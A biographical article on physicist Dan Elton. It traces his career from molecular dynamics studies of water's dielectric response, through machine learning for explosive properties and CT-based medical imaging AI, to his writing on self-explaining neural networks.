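# Dan Elton: from computational physics to medical imaging AI and metascience

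## Career in outline and doctoral research on water

Daniel C. Elton, who writes as Dan Elton, is an American physicist. He began by simulating liquid water, turned to machine learning for chemistry and medicine, and now works in metascience, the scientific study of how science is done. He also writes the Substack newsletter *More is Different*. He says on Manifund, a site where donors fund public-interest projects, that he has co-authored about 45 peer-reviewed papers.

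He studied physics at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State. Sigma Pi Sigma's *Daniel Elton*, which he wrote himself for the physics honor society, dates his degree to 2009, but Foresight Institute's *Daniel Elton* dates it to 2010. Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Daniel C. Elton* also gives 2009 but lists him as a graduate teaching assistant until 2010, which may explain the discrepancy. The earliest entries in his online publication list, delton137's *Research*, are two papers on turbulence from 2009 and 2010, one of them about the solar wind.

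Elton earned his PhD at Stony Brook University in 2016. Marivi Fernández-Serra advised his thesis, *Understanding the Dielectric Properties of Water*. From 2017 to January 2019 he was a postdoc at the University of Maryland, College Park, where he applied machine learning to explosives and other molecules. He then moved that month to the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to work on AI that reads medical scans. His title there was contract staff scientist, according to Carboncopies' *Daniel Elton*.

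On Manifund, Elton says he spent three years as a staff scientist at NIH. If he means the Clinical Center alone, he left it around the start of 2022. By February 2024 he was a data scientist at Mass General Brigham, the Boston hospital group, according to The AI in Business Podcast's *Generative AI for Healthcare* (2024). He listed the same employer that April on a preprint, Elton, Dasegowda and colleagues (2024), *No-code machine learning in radiology*. Neither the interviews nor his publication list shows when he joined or left. By April 2025 he had returned to NIH, at its National Human Genome Research Institute, according to The AI in Business Podcast's *Breaking Down AI's Role in Genomics and Polygenic Risk Prediction* (2025). Emerj's *Driving Disease Risk Prediction and Preventative Healthcare with AI* lists Mass General Brigham among his previous roles. He now runs the Metascience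 Observatory, which uses language models to collect replications of experiments and won a grant from the ACX Grants program in 2025.

### Molecular dynamics and neural networks

Elton's doctoral research relied on molecular dynamics, which simulates a material by computing the forces on its atoms and moving them in many tiny time steps. A simulation starts with a few hundred molecules in a box. The program calculates the force on each atom from the positions of the others, using either a formula or quantum mechanics. It then uses Newton's second law to convert the forces into accelerations, moves the atoms forward by about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), and recomputes the forces. At the 2-femtosecond step Elton used for rigid water molecules, simulating 20 nanoseconds takes ten million steps. A molecule that leaves through one face of the box re-enters through the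 opposite face, so the water has no surface, and a thermostat in the program adjusts the atoms' motion to hold the temperature steady. The result is a record of positions and velocities whose accuracy depends on the accuracy of the forces.

Most of his work since 2017 uses neural networks instead. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, and passes the results to the next layer. The weights start out random, so the outputs are useless at first. To train the network, a program feeds it examples with known answers, such as molecules with known densities, and combines the errors into one number, the loss. The program uses calculus to find how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then shifts all the weights a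 little in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this process thousands or millions of times. A large network can reach a low loss by memorizing its examples, so researchers test the finished network on examples left out of training.

### Computing the dielectric constant

A material's dielectric constant measures how strongly the material weakens an electric field inside it. Water's is unusually high, about 78 at room temperature, which is a large part of why water dissolves salts so well. It is high because each water molecule is a small electric dipole, with negative charge toward the oxygen and positive charge toward the hydrogens, and in an applied field the dipoles turn so that their own field opposes it.

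A simulation can find the constant without applying any field, because the way the dipoles fluctuate on their own determines how they would respond to one. Elton and Fernández-Serra (2014), in *Polar nanoregions in water*, a paper in the *Journal of Chemical Physics*, used the standard relation

$$\varepsilon(0)-\varepsilon_\infty=\frac{\langle \mathbf{M}^2\rangle-\langle \mathbf{M}\rangle^2}{3k_B\,\epsilon_0\,T\,V}$$

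Here ε(0) is the dielectric constant in a steady field, and ε∞ is the part due to fast electronic response, which is 1 for rigid molecules. **M** is the total dipole moment of the box, the angle brackets denote an average over the run, *T* is the temperature, *V* is the volume, *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant, and ϵ₀ is the electric constant.

A box of 512 water molecules at 298 K is about 2.5 nanometers wide, and each molecule has a dipole of 2.95 debye, the experimental value for the liquid. If the molecules pointed in independent directions, the average of **M** would be zero and the average of **M**² would be 512 × 2.95², or about 4,460 square debye, which corresponds to a typical total dipole of 67 debye. The right-hand side would then be 29.5 and the dielectric constant about 30. To reach the real value of 78.4, the average of **M**² has to be 2.6 times as large, for a typical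 total of 108 debye. This factor of 2.6 is the Kirkwood factor, a measure of how much neighboring dipoles line up. In water they line up because hydrogen bonds hold each molecule at an angle to its neighbors.

The simulation therefore has to capture a slow collective fluctuation accurately. For one popular water model, five runs of 50 nanoseconds had shown that the dielectric constant takes at least 20 nanoseconds to settle to within 1%. In acetonitrile, a polar liquid without hydrogen bonds, it settles to within 5% in 0.4 nanoseconds. Water takes longer at low temperatures. Elton and Fernández-Serra needed 1 to 2 nanoseconds at 400 K and more than 100 at 220 K. Many older published values came from runs that were too short. An earlier group had reported that changing the thermostat shifted the constant by 5%, but Elton and Fernández-Serra found no such effect and attributed the shift to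 the earlier runs lasting only 8 nanoseconds.

They mainly asked which features a water model needs, and compared three models of similar shape. TIP4P/2005 has rigid molecules. TIP4P/2005f is the same model with bonds that stretch and bend. TTM3F is flexible and also polarizable, meaning that a molecule's charge shifts in response to its neighbors.

| At about 300 K | Dipole (debye) | Dielectric constant | Fall in the constant per kelvin | Kirkwood factor |
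|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIP4P/2005 (rigid) | 2.31 | 59.3 | 0.18 | 3.26 |
| TIP4P/2005f (flexible) | 2.32 | 58.8 | 0.20 | 3.18 |
| TTM3F (flexible, polarizable) | 2.75 | 94.4 | 0.46 | 3.66 |
| Experiment | 2.95 | 78.6 | 0.40 | 2.64 |

Making the molecules flexible changed almost nothing except at high frequencies. Making them polarizable changed a good deal, but did little to improve the accuracy of the dielectric constant, which is about 25% too low in the two simpler models and 20% too high in TTM3F. TTM3F does get the constant's change with temperature nearly right, because its molecules' dipoles shrink as the water warms, even at fixed density. This temperature dependence matters when computing how water arranges itself around a dissolved ion. TTM3F also has a weak absorption peak near 200 cm⁻¹, where real water absorbs but the non-polarizable models do not. In all three models, the dipoles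 line up too strongly.

The paper's title refers to a proposed similarity between water and relaxor ferroelectrics. Relaxors are solids with patches, nanometers across, whose dipoles point the same way and relax more or less independently of neighboring patches. Elton and Fernández-Serra noted that water's dielectric response varies with frequency and temperature in much the same way, and proposed that water has short-lived patches too. They put the radius of these patches at 1.5 nanometers at most, enough to hold about 420 molecules, because the dipoles behaved like a featureless medium beyond that distance. The proposal is more an analogy than a finding. The temperature law that water shares with relaxors also fits dipolar glasses, and its origin is poorly understood in all three.

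### Phonon-like waves in the liquid

If dipoles in water stay aligned over a nanometer or more, they might also vibrate together over that distance. A phonon is a vibration that travels through a material as a wave shared by many atoms. Phonons are common in crystals, but chemists usually attribute the vibrations of a liquid to single molecules or small clusters. In *The hydrogen bond network of water supports propagating optical phonon-like modes* (preprint 2015, published in *Nature Communications* in 2016), Elton and Fernández-Serra argued that some of water's vibrations travel along its network of hydrogen bonds. The Lifeboat Foundation calls this Elton's most notable work.

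The argument starts from a mismatch between water's Raman and infrared spectra. Water molecules rotate back and forth in place, a motion called libration. In Raman spectra, which record light that changes color as it scatters, libration produces three overlapping peaks near 435, 600 and 770 cm⁻¹ (waves per centimeter; a higher number means a faster vibration). The usual interpretation assigned one peak to each kind of libration: twisting (the lowest peak), rocking and wagging. But twisting does not change the molecule's dipole, so it cannot absorb infrared light, and an infrared spectrum should lack the lowest peak and keep the upper two. Measured infrared spectra instead have peaks at about 380 and 665 cm⁻¹ and lack the highest Raman peak.

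Elton and Fernández-Serra resolved this by distinguishing between transverse waves, in which the dipoles swing across the wave's direction, and longitudinal waves, in which they swing along it. The longitudinal motion bunches up positive charge in one place and negative charge half a wavelength further on, and the field between the bunches stiffens the vibration and raises its frequency. An infrared experiment records only the transverse response, but the longitudinal one can be calculated from the same data. If ε(ω) is the dielectric constant at frequency ω, the transverse response at long wavelengths is ε(ω) − 1 and the longitudinal response is 1 − 1/ε(ω). They applied both formulas to published optical measurements at 300 K and found the libration peak at 556 cm⁻¹ in the transverse spectrum and 759 cm⁻¹ in the longitudinal one.

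In this interpretation, the highest Raman peak is the longitudinal wave, which explains why it doesn't appear in the infrared. The lowest peak is the transverse wave, and the middle one is what remains of the wagging of single molecules. The fit is better for the highest peak (759 against 770) than for the lowest (556 against 435), where the band is broad and its maximum is only a rough guide to the frequency.

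A gap of about 200 cm⁻¹ between the two is a sign of long-range forces between dipoles, as in ice. In a simple crystal the gap obeys the Lyddane–Sachs–Teller relation,

$$\frac{\omega_{LO}^2}{\omega_{TO}^2}=\frac{\varepsilon(0)}{\varepsilon_\infty}$$

where LO and TO stand for the longitudinal and transverse optical vibrations. The gap cannot establish by itself that anything travels, since, as the paper concedes, the relation follows from large-scale electrodynamics and gives little insight into what the molecules do.

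The case for travelling waves therefore depends on simulation. For a chosen wavelength, the program sums the dipoles in the box with a phase that follows the wave, splits the sum into a longitudinal part (along the wave) and a transverse part (across it), and tracks how each part oscillates and dies away. The frequency of the libration peak changed with wavelength, clearly in the longitudinal case and slightly in the transverse one, whereas a molecule rocking by itself would have the same frequency at every wavelength. The peak followed curves like those of optical phonons. The slope of such a curve gives the speed of the wave, which in TIP4P/2005f was about 2,700 meters per second for longitudinal waves and 1,800 for transverse ones, compared with 1,500 for ordinary sound in water.

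The estimated distance the waves travel depends on the method used. Multiplying speed by lifetime gives the more cautious estimate. At 300 K the longitudinal wave lasts 0.44 picoseconds, about a dozen oscillations, and travels about 1.1 nanometers. The transverse wave lasts 0.18 picoseconds and travels 0.3 nanometers, roughly the distance between neighboring molecules. The second method measures how much molecules at each distance contribute to the peak. Those contributions extended to 3 nanometers for the longitudinal wave and 2 for the transverse. The abstract's "up to two nanometers" is based on this kind of evidence. The simulation box was only 4 nanometers wide, and Elton and Fernández-Serra themselves called for larger ones. The term "phonon-like" seems about right for the longitudinal wave but generous for the transverse one.

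Other parts of the paper are less settled. The gap grows as water warms, from 179 cm⁻¹ at 253 K to 203 cm⁻¹ at 300 K in the measurements and more steeply in the simulations, although the falling dielectric constant should shrink it. Elton and Fernández-Serra suspected a change in the local arrangement of molecules but did not demonstrate one. They also studied two other liquids to check that hydrogen bonds carry the waves. Methanol, which forms hydrogen-bonded chains, had a similar gap of about 100 cm⁻¹. One of acetonitrile's peaks also moved with wavelength, although acetonitrile has no hydrogen bonds and should have shown no such effect. They could not tell which motion was responsible. The faster stretching of the oxygen–hydrogen bond showed wave-like behavior only in the polarizable model, at frequencies where treating the nuclei as classical particles is a poor approximation.

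Ricci and colleagues had already found the longitudinal mode in simulations in 1989, and Bopp and Kornyshev had remarked in the 1990s that it resembled an optical phonon. Elton and Fernández-Serra added the transverse partner, the new interpretation of the Raman peaks and the estimates of range. Elton then looked for the same ice-like behavior at much lower frequencies.

### Debye relaxation and quantum nuclei

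Water absorbs microwaves most strongly around 20 gigahertz, in a broad peak named after the physicist Peter Debye. Microwave ovens depend on this absorption. The peak has almost exactly the shape expected if dipoles throughout the liquid lose their alignment with a single time constant, about 8 picoseconds. This is odd because hydrogen bonds in simulations break and re-form at a wide range of rates. Debye's 1929 theory treats each molecule as a ball turning in a viscous fluid, and it fits the data with a radius of 1.44 ångströms, which matches the size of a water molecule. In *The origin of the Debye relaxation in liquid water*, Elton (2017) followed earlier critics in calling this match a coincidence, because the same formula gives radii about half the true size for most other molecular liquids and because water molecules turn in sudden jumps.

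He simulated 10,000 molecules for 4 nanoseconds, cut the box into smaller cubes and measured how fast each cube's total dipole faded. The rate matched that of the bulk only for cubes about 2 nanometers wide. Two related methods that used spheres gave a radius of 1.5 nanometers, or about 470 molecules. This is evidence against theories that attribute the peak to one molecule hopping or turning after a bond breaks. The exact size is less certain, because in a similar test with cubes in the 2014 paper, the rate levelled off only at 4 nanometers.

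Elton favored a 2016 proposal by Popov and colleagues that the peak comes from defects in the network, where two hydrogen bonds share one atom. In their account, these defects hop from molecule to molecule, much as similar defects do in ice. He acknowledged that clusters relaxing as units would also fit the distances he found, and his simulations did not track individual defects. A rival theory based on ions was less convincing because it requires nearly 10% of the molecules to be ionized, while ordinary simulations reproduce the peak without ions.

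In the same paper, Elton questioned how experimenters fit water's spectrum. Water absorbs more on the high-frequency side than a single Debye peak allows, so they had been adding a second peak and, more recently, a third. Elton tested such fits against a generalized form of the Lyddane–Sachs–Teller relation, which ties all the peaks together. For his data, the combined result should have been 48. One of his better fits with three Debye peaks gave 456, while removing the third gave 22 and barely reduced the fit's accuracy. Neither result matches 48, but the much larger error with the third peak makes that peak look like an artifact.

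The last of the water papers deals with the assumption that nuclei are classical particles. Hydrogen is so light that its nucleus spreads out like a wave, which changes the liquid's structure. The standard way to account for this, path integral molecular dynamics, replaces each nucleus with a ring of copies, or beads, joined by springs. With 32 beads, the computer has to calculate the forces 32 times at every step, which takes a great deal of computing time when the forces come from density functional theory, a quantum-mechanical calculation of the electrons.

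Elton, Fritz and Fernández-Serra (2018), in *Using a monomer potential energy surface to perform approximate path integral molecular dynamics simulation*, which appeared in a journal in 2019, avoided most of that cost by splitting the forces in two. The spread of the hydrogen nucleus matters most within its own molecule, where an accurate ready-made formula gives the energy of a single water molecule for any bond lengths and angle. Their program evaluates this cheap formula for every bead. It runs the expensive calculation once per step, with each nucleus at the center of its ring, to get the forces between molecules. To avoid counting the energy within each molecule twice, it subtracts the part that density functional theory had already included:

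$$V' = V_{\text{DFT}} - \sum_I V_{1,\text{DFT}}(I) + \sum_I V_{1,\text{PS}}(I)$$

The sums run over the molecules, and PS stands for Partridge and Schwenke, who devised the accurate formula. Substituting this formula also corrects an error in how density functional theory describes the molecule. The speed-up was about 30-fold.

In a test with TTM3F water, the shortcut came close to the full method. Molecules diffused at 2.9 units, compared with 3.0 for the full method and 2.7 for classical nuclei. The test favored the shortcut because TTM3F already has a version of the Partridge–Schwenke formula built in. With density functional theory, Elton and colleagues could compare the two methods only for single molecules and a cluster of five. The structure agreed well, but the vibration spectrum had two exaggerated peaks, near 2,250 and 5,250 cm⁻¹. Refitting did not remove the peaks, and they also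 appeared with a single bead, which suggests that the energy formula caused them rather than the rings. Two other groups had recently published a similar shortcut that used a different fast calculation as the inner one.

The subtracted term needs a separate fit for each version of density functional theory. Elton and colleagues adjusted 245 coefficients to match the computed energies of 1,176 bent and stretched water molecules, and called this the hardest part of the work. An early fit covered bond lengths only up to 1.4 ångströms, and simulated molecules occasionally flew apart until the team extended it to 1.7. They saw this fitting as the main obstacle for molecules other than water, and pointed to recent work that used neural networks for the fitting.

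## Machine learning for molecules and medical scans

At the University of Maryland, Elton moved from simulating one molecule to predicting the properties of many. The US Office of Naval Research supported the project, which aimed to speed up the search for new explosives. Militaries have relied on a handful of explosives, including TNT and RDX, since the Second World War. CL-20, one of the few newer ones made on an industrial scale, took about 15 years to develop and another 15 to bring into production. Chemists already screened candidates by computer before making them, but the quantum-mechanical calculations could take hours or days for each molecule, while a trained machine-learning model could predict its properties in milliseconds.

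### Predicting the properties of explosives

In *Applying machine learning techniques to predict the properties of energetic materials* (2018), Elton, Boukouvalas and colleagues tried this with only 109 molecules from ten chemical families, when similar studies typically used 10,000 to 100,000. Elton wrote the code and most of the paper. The model was trained to predict values that Huang and Massa had computed, not measured in a laboratory. They had calculated each molecule's heat of formation, taken most of the densities from crystal databases, and put both into a program that computes how a detonation proceeds, so the model learned to reproduce their calculation, including any errors in it.

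A model of this kind needs every molecule as a list of numbers of the same length, and the paper mainly compares ways of making that list. The simplest is a single number, the oxygen balance, which compares the oxygen in a molecule with the amount its carbon and hydrogen need to burn completely:

$$OB_{100}=\frac{100}{n_{\text{atoms}}}\left(n_O-2n_C-\frac{n_H}{2}\right)$$

Bond counting uses more of the structure. The 109 molecules contain 20 types of bond, and the program counts how many of each type a molecule has. Nitromethane, CH₃NO₂, has three C–H bonds, one C–N, one N–O and one N=O, so its list is 3, 1, 1, 1 and sixteen zeros. Its oxygen balance is 100/7 × (2 − 2 − 1.5), or about −21. Methyl nitrite has the same atoms and so the same oxygen balance, but its bond counts differ because it has a C–O bond where nitromethane has a C–N.

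The Coulomb matrix contains much more information. It has an entry for every pair of atoms, equal to the product of their nuclear charges divided by the distance between them, so it captures the molecule's three-dimensional shape. "Bag of bonds" sorts those entries by type of bond into a list of 2,527 numbers. Elton and his colleagues also tried fingerprints, which record the small fragments present in a molecule, and a list of 21 features that they picked using chemical knowledge.

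They tested each representation with several models. The best was usually kernel ridge regression, which predicts a property of a new molecule from its similarity to the molecules in the training set:

$$f(\mathbf{x})=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i\,k(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{x}_i)$$

Here **x** is the new molecule's list, **x**ᵢ is the list for training molecule *i*, and *k* is a similarity score that equals 1 for identical lists and falls toward 0 as they become more different. The fitting procedure chooses the weights αᵢ to match the known values, with a penalty on large weights to keep the model from fitting noise in the small dataset. The team trained the model on 87 molecules, tested it on the other 22, and averaged the errors over 20 random splits.

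| Property | Average value | Error from always guessing the average | Error with bond counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density (g/cm³) | 1.86 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Explosive energy (kJ/cm³) | 3.93 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Detonation velocity (km/s) | 8.47 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Detonation pressure (GPa) | 32.1 | 4.88 | 2.90 |

Bond counting was the best single representation for nearly every property. Elton and colleagues reported errors of 4% for density and velocity and 11% for energy and pressure. The molecules have similar densities, so the 4% error is only a small improvement on guessing the average, which is about 6% off. For explosive energy, the full Coulomb matrix barely beat guessing. With so few examples, a model cannot learn to extract the useful chemistry from a detailed description, so it helps to supply that chemistry directly. Combining bond counts with the hand-picked features and a fingerprint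 reduced the energy error by roughly another tenth.

The results within chemical families are weaker. When the team predicted each molecule's explosive energy from all the others, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.97 among the six relatives of the explosive HMX, but 0.25 among the 20 pyrazoles and zero among the 18 linear molecules. For the last two families, the model could estimate roughly how energetic the group was but could not identify the best member, which a chemist comparing close relatives wants to know. The prediction for cubane, whose carbon atoms form a cube, was among the three worst. Cubane's bent bonds store strain energy, and none of the representations included strain.

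More data would reduce the error, but slowly. The team added about 300 molecules from another source and found that the error fell in proportion to *N*<sup>−β</sup>, where *N* is the number of training molecules and β is between 0.15 and 0.30. At that rate, halving the error would take about 10 to 100 times as many molecules.

Elton was also second author of *Machine Learning of Energetic Material Properties*, a companion paper with the US Army Research Laboratory. Barnes, Elton and colleagues (2018) concluded that models trained on small datasets can be accurate enough for screening. That seems fair for rejecting poor candidates, but less so for ranking good ones.

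All of these models evaluate molecules that someone has already thought of. In 2019, Elton and three of his Maryland colleagues published *Deep learning for molecular design*, a review of neural networks that propose new ones. In one design, the autoencoder, an encoder network compresses a molecule's written formula into a short list of numbers, and a decoder network learns to rebuild the formula from the list. Once both have trained on many known molecules, a program can adjust the numbers to raise a predicted property, and the decoder turns them back into a formula, which may describe a molecule nobody has made. The review also covers recurrent networks, which write a formula one character at a time, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for producing molecules with the desired properties. Researchers had already used methods like these to design peptides against bacteria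 and cancer. All these methods depend on the accuracy of the property predictor, because a search for high predicted values will also find molecules for which the prediction is wrong.

### Finding kidney stones

At the NIH Clinical Center, Elton joined radiologist Ronald Summers's laboratory, which develops software to measure organs and signs of disease on medical scans. Much of Elton's work there used CT. A CT scanner takes X-ray images from many angles, and a computer combines them into a three-dimensional grid of small blocks called voxels. Each voxel has a number representing how strongly the tissue there absorbs X-rays. Calcium absorbs X-rays strongly, so bones and most kidney stones look bright, while fat looks dark. Measuring an organ or lesion usually begins with segmentation, or marking the voxels that belong to it.

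Elton's publication list, under the username delton137, has about two dozen medical imaging papers from his time in this laboratory. He was first author of three: one on numbering the vertebrae in large sets of scans, one on predicting heart disease and death, and one on kidney stones. *A deep learning system for automated kidney stone detection and volumetric segmentation* (2022) appeared in *Medical Physics*, with Turkbey, Pickhardt and Summers as co-authors.

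Doctors use a stone's size to help decide how to treat it. Earlier research had shown that volume is more informative and reproducible than width. A stone that grows from 4 to 5 millimeters across nearly doubles in volume. But measuring volume by hand is laborious. Nobody had built a deep learning system to do it on low-dose scans, which are noisy, or tested one on a large group of patients from another institution.

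Elton and his co-authors started with 91 scans on which people had marked kidney stones by hand, and added 89 scans without stones. All were CT colonography scans, which doctors order to look for colon cancer. Half of the data went into training and half into testing, to allow a comparison with an earlier system. The new system works in five steps:

1. A neural network of a type called a 3D U-Net finds the kidneys. It slides small filters over the scan and shrinks the result several times to take in the wider surroundings. It then enlarges the result again, restoring fine detail saved along the way, and labels each voxel as kidney or not. Restricting the search to the kidneys excludes ribs, spine and other bright objects.
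2. A filter reduces the noise. It smooths areas where brightness changes gradually but preserves sharp edges, because ordinary blurring could erase a stone only a few voxels wide.
3. The program picks out the voxels above a brightness threshold.
4. Starting from those voxels, it adds suitable neighbors until each bright clump forms one object. The number of voxels in the clump gives its volume.
5. A second neural network, with 13 layers, examines each clump and separates stones from false alarms.

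On the test half, the system found 86% of the real stones (a sensitivity of 0.86), with an average of one false alarm for every two scans. Both figures depend on the cutoff that the researchers choose for the second network's scores, which rate every clump. A lower cutoff would catch more stones but let through more false alarms. The earlier system, which did not use deep learning, had a sensitivity of 0.52. The new system's volumes also correlated closely with the manual ones (*r*² = 0.95), although a method that measured every stone a little too large could correlate just as well.

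The outside test used scans of 6,185 patients from a separate institution. The team knew which of these patients had stones but not where the stones were, so it tested whether the system could identify the patients who had them. It measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with stones gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without them. Suppose three patients with stones score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two without stones score 0.6 and 0.2. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The kidney stone system had an AUC of 0.95, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

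At the cutoff with the best combined result, the system identified 88% of the patients with stones and correctly cleared 91% of those without. Many of its positive results would be false where stones are uncommon. If 80 people out of 1,000 had stones, the system would flag about 70 of them and about 83 of the other 920. Elton and his co-authors described its performance as higher on the outside patients than on their own test set, but the two tests are hard to compare because a system that finds only one of a patient's three stones has classified the patient correctly but missed two stones.

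According to *Urological diagnostics based on kidney stone detection in CT imaging*, a later paper on a rival detector, early neural networks had already flagged scans containing urinary stones with an AUC of about 0.95, but they did not locate the stones precisely or measure them. Summers's group developed the measurement further. *Fully Automated Longitudinal Assessment of Renal Stone Burden on Serial CT Imaging* (Mukherjee, Lee and colleagues, 2023), with Elton as third author, automated the tracking of stones over time, using 259 scans from 113 patients under treatment. The follow-up scans used an even lower dose of radiation than the initial scans and covered only the kidneys.

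### Opportunistic screening

The kidney stone study's use of colonography scans is an example of opportunistic screening, which means measuring signs of disease on a scan taken for another reason. The patient needs no extra appointment or radiation. Radiologists concentrating on the original question may leave other findings out of their reports. Yardeni, Shen, Elton and colleagues told a liver conference in 2022 that automated diagnosis had shown that fatty liver was underreported, according to delton137.

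Plaque that hardens the arteries is another such finding, and it signals a risk of heart disease. Small plaques in the arteries near the center of the kidney were a common cause of false alarms in the stone system. In 2020 Summers published a deep learning method for measuring plaque on abdominal scans, with Elton second among 15 authors. The method worked on scans with and without injected contrast dye. The dye makes blood bright, so a simple brightness threshold can't separate it from the calcium in plaque.

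Plaque was one of five kinds of measurement that a larger system from the same group used to predict a patient's risk of dying. The others were bone density, muscle, liver fat and the distribution of belly fat. In *Cardiovascular disease and all-cause mortality risk prediction from abdominal CT*, Elton, Chen and colleagues (2021) tried to replace all five with one neural network that uses the entire abdominal scan. Elton was first author. The scans came from patients who had colon cancer screening at the University of Wisconsin. Of the 6,775 whose survival the researchers could follow for five years, 216 died. To discourage the network from memorizing its examples, the researchers trained it together with a second network that reconstructed each scan from a summary of 256 numbers.

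The combined network predicted five-year survival with an AUC of 0.787, practically the same as the five-part system's 0.789, and took about four seconds per scan. For heart attack, stroke or heart failure within five years, its AUC was 0.767. The Framingham risk score, which doctors calculate from age, sex, cholesterol and blood pressure, had an AUC of 0.688 for survival in similar patients. That comparison somewhat favors the network, because the Framingham score is designed to predict heart disease, not death from every cause. The redrawing step may not have helped. Without it the AUC was 0.768, and Elton and colleagues acknowledged that the difference was not statistically significant. The combined network is simpler to run than the five-part system, but it gives doctors a risk estimate with no explanation, a problem Elton was writing about in the same years.

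The 2022 study of type 2 diabetes in *Radiology* kept the separate measurements. Hima Tallam was first author and Elton second of six. RSNA's *Artificial Intelligence May Improve Diabetes Diagnosis* (2022), a press release from the society that publishes the journal, describes 8,992 people who had colon cancer screening in Wisconsin, 572 of them with diagnosed diabetes. A neural network trained on 424 images outlined the pancreas, and the researchers compared its density and shape, along with body fat, muscle and neighboring organs. People with diabetes had more fat around their organs and a less dense pancreas, because fat had built up inside it. The best predictors were the share of fat in the pancreas, the complexity of its shape, arterial plaque, liver density and body mass index. The hope is that scans might catch the disease early. One man's pancreas already had low density 595 days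 before his diagnosis, though this is only one case.

The pancreas is hard to outline, especially in thin people, who have little fat to separate it from its neighbors. Researchers grade an outline with the Dice coefficient,

$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

where *A* and *B* are the sets of voxels marked by the computer and by a person. If each marks 100 voxels and they agree on 80, the coefficient is 0.8. In five example patients, ordered from least to most abdominal fat, it was 0.36, 0.62, 0.78, 0.81 and 0.86. RSNA nevertheless reports virtually no difference from manual analysis. In 25 randomly chosen patients, the automatic and manual values for average density did agree almost perfectly, and a rough outline may be good enough for an average. But people with diabetes tend to have more abdominal fat, so the software measures them more accurately than it measures thin healthy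 people, and part of the apparent difference between the groups could come from that.

### A platform for clinicians at Mass General Brigham

All of these systems needed programmers, so at Mass General Brigham, Elton worked on a way for clinicians to train models without them. He was first of 12 authors on the no-code preprint of April 2024, which describes a web application that retrieves images from the hospital's clinical systems and lets users label them, for instance as showing a fracture or not. The application divides the labeled images into three sets. It trains a neural network on the first set and checks the error on the second, stopping when that error levels off because further training would mostly make the network memorize the training images. It then reports the AUC and other measures of accuracy.

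In the first trial, researchers labeled 4,135 collarbone X-rays from 2,039 patients at 13 sites. The resulting model detected fractures with 90% sensitivity, 87% specificity and an AUC of 0.95. At those rates, in a set of 100 X-rays of which 20 showed fractures, it would catch 18 of the fractures and raise about ten false alarms. Elton and colleagues judged this at least as good as similar published models. A separate paper in *Clinical Imaging* covers the fracture study, with Dasegowda as first author and Elton as third. The team later used the platform to train a model that finds ultrasound frames containing personal information, and used that model to help anonymize a large research dataset.

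With about two X-rays per patient, a test of this kind is fair only if all of a patient's images go in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the network can recognize a bone in the test that it saw in training. A programmer would normally check for this, but on a no-code platform the software has to keep each patient's images together, because the clinician may not know to check.

### Automated CT screening since 2025

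These results all predate 2025. Researchers can now start from ready-made tools such as TotalSegmentator instead of training their own network to outline each organ. The newer studies mostly address the same diseases. Like the older ones, they analyze existing scans, so they test whether software can detect a disease, not whether an automatic warning improves patients' health.

Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reported on a diabetes study of 9,772 patients that compared three pancreas segmentation tools, including TotalSegmentator, and found an average AUC of 0.87. In *Data driven abdominal phenotypes of type 2 diabetes* (2026), Vanderbilt University researchers used TotalSegmentator to turn the scans of 1,728 patients into 88 measurements of organs, muscle and fat. A model predicted diabetes from these measurements with moderate accuracy (AUCs from 0.72 upward). The researchers also analyzed lean,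 overweight and obese patients separately, which makes it harder for a model to succeed just by recognizing who is heavy.

Work on plaque and stones continues. *Neural network assessment of aortic, iliac, renal, and mesenteric artery calcification* (Halkoaho, Niiranen and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that scores calcium in the abdominal arteries on contrast-enhanced scans, trained on 147 scans and tested on 76. *Assessing Change in Stone Burden on Baseline and Follow-Up CT* (Kaviani, Froelich and colleagues, 2025) compares automatic volume measurements with radiologists' judgments of whether kidney stones had grown in 157 patients who had repeat scans. Several of Elton's co-authors on the no-code platform worked on this study at Massachusetts General Hospital.

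## Papers on explanation and online writing about AI

While he worked at NIH, Elton also wrote, in a personal capacity, about why neural networks fail. Two papers from 2020 contain most of the ideas behind his later posts on language models. Both depend on a distinction between interpolation (predicting between known examples) and extrapolation (predicting beyond their range). Elton thought neural networks interpolate well but cannot extrapolate.

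### Models that explain themselves

Some of Elton's own networks were brittle, including those he trained to find the first lumbar vertebra on CT scans. A radiologist follows the spine down to the last vertebra with ribs and takes the next one. In *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*, Elton (2020) suspected that his networks used a cruder method, such as locating the bright object just above the kidneys. The usual tools for checking this were unreliable. Saliency maps, for example, are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a network's answer, but other researchers had found that they barely change when someone scrambles many of the network's layers.

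Elton proposed networks that output an explanation with every decision, and considered how to check that the explanation is true. Two groups had already built networks that classify lung nodules as cancerous or benign and also rate them for features that radiologists look for, such as roundness and spikes at the edge. Both groups said the ratings explained the diagnosis, because the two outputs branch off from a shared layer. Elton objected that neither group had shown a link between the ratings and the diagnosis.

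His main check uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero for two unrelated quantities. For each feature, the program calculates

$$R(A_j)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} MI(L_i,D)\;MI(L_i,A_j)$$

where *D* is the diagnosis, *A*ⱼ is the rating for feature *j*, and *L*ᵢ is the output of unit *i* in the shared layer. Suppose the layer has two units, and the diagnosis shares 0.6 bits with unit 1 and none with unit 2. If the rating for spikes shares 0.5 bits with unit 1 only, its score is 0.3. If the rating for texture shares 0.5 bits with unit 2 only, its score is zero, and texture should not appear in the explanation.

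A high score does not prove that the network uses spikiness to reach its diagnosis. Spiky nodules are more often cancerous, so a unit may track both spikiness and cancer even if the network never uses the spikes. Elton cautioned in a footnote that the method does not measure how information flows through the network. A more direct test would alter the units that track spikiness and see whether the diagnosis changes.

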